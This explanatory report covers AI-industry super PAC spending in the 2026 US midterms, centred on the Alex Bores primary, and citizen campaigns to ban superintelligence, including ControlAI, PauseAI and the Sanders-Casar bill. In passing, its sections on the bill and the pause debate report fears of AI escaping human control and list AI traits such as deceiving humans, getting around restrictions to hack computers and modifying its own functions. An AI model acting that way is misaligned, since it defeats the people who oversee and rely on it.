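The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal attempts to block state laws without adequate federal rules to replace them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helps lead it. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the network's centre. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, according to WYSU (2026).

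*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its gift from being used on elections. By Koltai's figures, however, Public First Action gave its three super PACs $24.3 million. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly, because when one donor pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million personally.

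Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Public First then formed to counter Leading the Future. Each side could tell its donors that it needed to match the other's spending.

### Ads about almost anything else

Both networks ran ads for Democrats and Republicans, and the ads seldom mentioned AI, according to Koltai's review of more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded Think Big, which praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. It also funded American Mission, which promoted the Republican Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, both in Texas.

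American Mission spent about $372,000 on one ad for Gober. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad's closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China".

The groups wanted friendly candidates to win, so they used whatever arguments appealed to voters in each district. A candidate's victory is therefore weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. A voter who chose Gober because he supported Trump may never have learned that an AI group had paid for the ad.

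### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future promised in November 2025 to stop his run for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose the winner.

The attack ads against Bores started in December. He bought no ads until 11 May, by which time he was already a leading contender, according to AIChief's *AI tried to bury him*. Groups on the other side then spent money to support him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him by Stan's count. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts Public First's spending at roughly $12 million and the total from all the groups supporting Bores at more than $18 million.

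Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The Information reports a margin of about 5,000 votes, which implies that about 122,000 people voted. The AI groups therefore spent about $225 per vote cast in the race.

Lasher's win was hardly a victory for the industry. He had co-sponsored Bores's law, campaigned on AI safety as Bores had, and supported a pause in building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you". Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead a policy team, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

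Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. He also claimed that the pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Kovacevich dismissed this, saying that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Leading the Future's statement on election night did not mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

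### What one race can show

The race shows that outspending an opponent by two to one is not enough to win. It doesn't show whether the attacks worked, because nobody knows how Bores would have done without them. The ads would have decided the race if, on balance, they had moved slightly more than 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher. They could also have helped Bores by making him famous. Or the spending for and against him could have had large effects that cancelled out.

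Other factors also influenced the race. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Manhattan Democrats are also unusual voters, and few other districts would have had two leading candidates who supported the same AI law.

### The general election

After the primaries, the AI groups spent much less. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had $34 million in cash across its network shortly before the election and more than $20 million afterwards. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres and AI that may take people's jobs.

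Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, by White's count. Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. However, more than half of the money on the Democratic side, about $27 million, went to the Bores primary, which a Democrat was bound to win.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The table, based mostly on the results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), shows six of the races in which AI groups spent money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran an ad promoting AI in Kansas.

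| Race | What an AI group spent | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, about $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
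| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

The AI groups spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race, although White's figure is lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Andrews had mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". A Democratic wave explains the results in the table better than voters' views on AI do. Public First won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it had supported one, so its position on AI can hardly explain both results.

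Other big donors to Republicans also did badly. *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gave more than $470 million to political groups this cycle, and that the Republican he supported for the Senate in Texas lost. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

### Why a win rate misleads

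After the election, Fairshake said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divides the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

White counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates American elections, called it a toss-up or gave one party only a slight lead, or if polls in a primary were close. The figures below, from White's guide to election night, cover cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together:

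| Type of contest | Number of contests | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for their candidate | 105 (61%) | $43.9 million (18%) |
| Their candidate likely to win | 20 (12%) | $25 million (10%) |
| Competitive | 44 (26%) | $179.9 million (72%) |
| Their candidate an underdog | 2 (1%) | $0.7 million (under 1%) |

Suppose that every favourite won and both underdogs lost. The groups would then have won 125 of 171 contests, or 73%, even if they had lost all 44 competitive ones. If they had picked sides in those 44 by coin toss, they would have won about 147 in total, or 86%, so a win rate of 86% is what one would expect if the money had no effect.

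Backing a sure winner may earn a group the gratitude of someone who will vote on AI bills, but it doesn't show that the group can win elections.

Counting dollars instead of races can also mislead. In the first twelve competitive races with a known result, cryptocurrency and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but about $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence of how AI groups fared. It is also unclear what counts as a win. Citation Needed's *Elections*, the page where White tracks the spending, typically counts a goal as achieved if a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost. By that test, Leading the Future succeeded in New York, although the winner had co-sponsored the same law.

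### Do the ads change votes?

Election spending could help a company by changing votes or frightening legislators. It could also draw more attention to an issue, which the company may not want. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for this last effect.

Experiments measure a campaign's effect on votes better than election results do, because they show what would have happened without the campaign. Researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts, then survey those voters and the ones it didn't contact. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Early contact sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had usually faded by election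 day.

Party loyalty probably explains much of this. Most people who vote in November know which party they prefer, and another leaflet seldom changes their minds. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and many are little known.

Most of these experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail. Super PACs spend heavily on television and online ads, but research on ads has found fairly similar results. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. They found that an ad changed people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point on average. An effect that small can still decide a very close race, and ads may matter more in races for lower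 offices, where voters know less about the candidates.

The AI groups were therefore sensible to concentrate on primaries. Their money plausibly changed the result in a few close ones, but it is much less likely that $4.8 million could have saved Graham from a national swing.

### Do they frighten legislators?

The threat of election spending can influence politicians even if the spending changes no votes, as long as they believe the threat. Bores warned that the attacks on him would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would matter little for AI policy and that a major aim was to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). A winning House campaign usually costs a few million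 dollars, so the prospect of $8 million in attack ads would worry almost any candidate.

The threat Leading the Future made in November 2025 does not seem to have deterred AI bills much. After it, New York and Illinois enacted their laws, and members of Congress made three serious proposals for a federal regulator. Governor Hochul weakened New York's bill a month after the threat, but the industry had already been lobbying against it for months.

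Public First also made the threat less frightening. A legislator who expects $8 million in attacks has less reason to give in if they also expect at least as much in support. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear much. Calvin is not neutral, but Leading the Future's later caution fits his view. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

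Legislators' fear of election spending is hard to measure because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record. A good test would compare how often members sponsored AI bills before and after the threat of spending, for those with and without a risky primary ahead. The cryptocurrency industry's experience suggests that such fear has a limited effect on legislators. In the autumn of 2026, the industry's main bill, the Clarity Act, fell far short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate (White, 2026, *Issue 110*), even though its super PAC, Fairshake, was spending more than in 2024.

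### Did the spending make AI a bigger issue?

Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded that the industry's groups had made the technology more visible to voters. The best evidence comes from New York, where Bores became well known after months of attacks and before he had bought an ad. Much of the press coverage was about the AI money, and reporters might have ignored a state legislator's views on safety frameworks if billionaires had not been fighting over his career.

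The effect on the rest of the country is harder to isolate, because people were also worried about data centres, jobs and new models. Most of the groups' ads did not mention AI, so they cannot have raised its profile directly. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, in which AI's importance to voters had risen more than any other issue's but still ranked 29th out of 39.

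## Citizens' campaigns to slow or ban superintelligence

Most people who want to slow AI development cannot fund a super PAC, so they sign statements, ask legislators for meetings and protest outside company offices. Their most ambitious demand is a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost any mental task. By September 2026, there were bills for such a ban in the United States and Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills to growing fears that AI will escape human control.

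### One sentence with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, development should stay prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

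In 2023 the same institute organized an open letter asking AI labs to pause their most advanced work for at least six months, but no leading developer did. One of the 2025 signatories stressed in Asia Times that the new statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

The signatories of an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence include Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

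Such different people could agree on the sentence partly because it leaves so much open. It does not define superintelligence or specify who decides whether scientists agree. A legislator can learn from it that the worry is not confined to one party, but not what to put in a bill. The signatories are also few in electoral terms, since even if all 50,000 were American voters, they would average only about 115 per House district.

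The signatures came from citizens, but the campaign was sponsored by a wealthy institute, which had received a cryptocurrency gift worth more than $600 million in 2021.

### ControlAI's meetings with legislators

In December 2024, staff at ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, began sending British parliamentarians unsolicited requests for meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation, reports that staff brief one legislator at a time on the risk of human extinction, then ask the legislator to publicly support binding regulation. ControlAI also gives citizens online tools for writing to politicians and journalists.

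ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the campaign first tried to make legislators aware of the problem and build a coalition. Staff made the case for prohibiting superintelligence only after legislators understood the problem better.

By January 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and had more than 110 British supporters, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). By March it had briefed 279 lawmakers, including some in Canada and Germany, and more than 90 US congressional offices. The number of British supporters reached 125 by 5 May. ControlAI lists among them Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and Sir John Whittingdale. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, is leading the effort, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be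 formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

This is a lot of support for a small group to win in 17 months, but the supporters make up less than a tenth of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses of Parliament. New supporters also joined more slowly in 2026, at about five a month instead of eight. The easiest people to persuade may have signed first, or the staff may have been busy in other countries. The supporters called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is milder than a ban, and recognized superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

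ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords, and it advised on an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Britain still lacks the AI law Labour promised in 2024.

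### Do legislators listen when people write to them?

ControlAI's figures cannot show how many legislators changed their minds, because those who accept a meeting about extinction may already be worried. A randomized experiment avoids this problem.

Daniel Bergan ran an experiment on lobbying by email in New Hampshire for *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). Two interest groups were asking their members to email state legislators in support of a workplace smoking ban. Bergan randomly chose which legislators the campaign would target, then compared their votes with those of the others. The emails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted.

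However, New Hampshire is an unusually easy place for a citizens' campaign to work. Its lower house has 400 members, who earn $100 a year and each represent about 3,500 people, so a few emails from neighbours stand out. A member of the US House represents more than 700,000 people and has staff to sort messages.

In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which of Michigan's 148 state legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

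The content of a message may matter more than how many people send it. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's House members. Members who received the results were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four experiments in two other state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect.

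Contacting legislators therefore sometimes works, probably best when they are undecided and hear from their own voters. However, none of these bills threatened an industry worth trillions of dollars. If the Michigan result held in Congress, contacting 100 members would win about 12 votes, but those votes could not pass a law while the majority's leaders kept AI bills from reaching a vote. Campaigners who want a federal law might do better to focus on those leaders and the committee chairs, although few citizens live in their districts.

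ControlAI could measure its own effect fairly cheaply. It could list legislators it has not yet approached, approach a random half this year and the rest next year, and compare what the two groups say and sign before it approaches the second.

### Protests outside the laboratories

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023. The group relies mainly on volunteers and wants a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe.

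In June 2025, several dozen PauseAI supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London offices over the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two months later, PauseAI's British branch organized the letter from 60 politicians on the same subject. The protest was small, but it concerned a specific promise that the politicians could check for themselves.

In September 2025 two protesters went on hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop developing more advanced models if other companies did too. In January 2026 Hassabis said that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data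 Center Moratorium Act*. He might well have said this without the hunger strike. His condition also let him keep working as before, because nobody else had paused.

The best evidence that protests can change policy comes from a much larger movement. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared these places with others that had a similar chance of rain but stayed dry. In the dry places, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively.

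Hundreds of thousands of people attended those rallies, and the movement they founded then worked on elections for years. A few dozen people outside an office cannot expect the same result, but they can attract journalists and new volunteers, which may be all a movement can hope for at this stage.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban goes further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition once its two conditions were met.

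*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms humans in most domains or mental tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader. It included systems that merely match humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

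The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 calculations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

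The bill's "fully staffed" requirement could take years to meet, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to recruit a few dozen specialists. A president who disliked the bill could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while another who disliked the pause could fill them with people who would approve everything.

The bill also bans AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Five of the six listed traits are the ability to:

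- automate AI research or greatly speed it up;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

A system with just one of the six traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company. The maximum penalty, which would apply in some cases, is 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer who knew there was a serious chance that a model had one of these traits and carried on anyway could face them.

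### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Critics object that current models already have these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's role in the research. Lawyers could argue about whether that is "greatly" faster, but the bill also bans the ability to automate AI research.

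Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. This answers the charge that the bill would ban all AI, but not that it would ban the leading models now in use. The sponsors may not see a ban on those models as a mistake, since they cited the models' abilities as a reason to act.

The critics are right about the wording. The trait of deceiving humans would cover almost any capable chatbot, because even an ordinary one can bluff in a card game. A hospital that used a frontier model to summarize patients' records might also be "deploying" a banned system. The drafters could fix this by having officials set a measurable threshold for each trait, as the National Security Agency does for hacking ability under Trump's order. They could also let companies keep using existing models while banning more capable ones.

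In November, Casar proposed that the new Congress take up a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. This would avoid much of the trouble with the list of traits, but it would still need a definition that separates a model designing its successor from one that helps a programmer find errors. Sanders and Casar's earlier bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

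### The arguments over a pause

The case for a pause starts with the fact that nobody knows how to ensure that very capable AI does what its developers intend. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister this in November. Learning from accidents is risky if a mistake could be irreversible, and writing laws takes longer than building models. Some employees of AI companies agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who both supported the bill. Scholz said that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

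Opponents reply that people would die if a pause delayed new medicines. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a year's delay would cause one million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points, even ignoring future generations. Anyone who believes that a pause would reduce the risk at all will probably think it would do so by more than that.

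The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a pause would make people safer. A pause in one country could let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead, which might raise the risk. Even a worldwide pause in training could backfire if companies kept building data centres, because AI capabilities could then increase suddenly when the pause ended. Researchers would also have less experience with advanced models by then.

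President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders wants him to agree on limits with Xi Jinping. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to pursue an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

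Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, shares part of that worry. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) thought the world might need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and certainly needed an AI agency, but he opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

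An agreement with China would answer the strongest objection, though each side would need a way to catch cheating. Large training runs are easier to detect than most computer programs because they require thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Detection would become harder if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. A treaty would also take time to negotiate, and the bill would stop American work before other countries had agreed to stop theirs. A law that took effect only once China accepted matching limits would avoid this problem, but China could then block the American limits by refusing to accept its own.

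### Large majorities and little law

The public appears to side with the campaigners. The Future of Life Institute surveyed about 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. According to figures quoted in a discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

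The institute campaigns for a ban, and its survey wording made agreement easy. Few people want an unsafe version of anything, and "proven safe" doesn't specify how much proof is needed, so someone who wants a month of testing could choose the same answer as someone who wants a permanent ban.

Vague wording is only part of the explanation, however. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults to choose between two policies, and the question stated the drawback of each. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

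The bigger problem is that AI seldom decides how people vote. It ranked only 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey. Suppose 64% of the 300,000 voters in a district want to stop superintelligence, but only one in 200 of them would change their vote over it. The campaign would have 192,000 sympathizers, but only 960 of them would switch their votes. A representative who won by 10,000 votes could ignore those 960 people, especially if a super PAC on the other side can spend millions.

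Gun control shows how long a gap between public opinion and law can last. About 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers in 2013, yet a bill to expand them got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents were a small minority of the public, but they belonged to well-organized groups and many voted on this issue alone.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state laws with public opinion on 39 policies and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. The match was better on issues that got more attention. For AI campaigners, persuading the next 10% of the public may therefore matter less than getting people who already agree to ask candidates about the issue. Sanders seems to agree. In September he said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive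 Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026).

### Does anger at data centres carry over?

Voters have been much tougher on data centres, the buildings that AI runs in. In November 2026 they opposed the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Olson's theory helps to explain the difference. People who live near a data centre worry about noise, water and their electricity bills. Each of them has a lot at stake, they can meet in a school hall, and they can win a local council decision or a ballot. The possible victims of a catastrophe caused by AI are everyone, rather than the residents of one place. Voters on a ballot measure also decide a single question, so it doesn't matter whether they consider data centres more important than healthcare.

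Some politicians are trying to connect data centres with the dangers of AI. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from those dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres, and that the same realignment could help a ban on superintelligence. Candidates may also conclude from Annie Andrews's win over "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina that it is safe to criticize AI companies.

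But companies can satisfy many local opponents without making AI any safer. They can pay for new power lines, use less water or build somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city's control and changed the cooling system to use less water.

Local opposition could still slow AI progress if it made computing scarce enough. But a ban on building data centres would block those for hospital records as well as those for training frontier models. Companies could also keep their research going by using more of their existing chips for it and leaving fewer for customers.

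Local protests have led to national policy before. In 1975 farmers and winegrowers in Wyhl, a village in West Germany, occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station, partly because they feared its steam would harm their vineyards. The station was never built, and the protest helped inspire a national movement that gave rise to the Green party in 1980. The Greens joined the federal government in 1998, and Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, 27 years after the occupation. Many people who want to ban superintelligence think they have only a few years.
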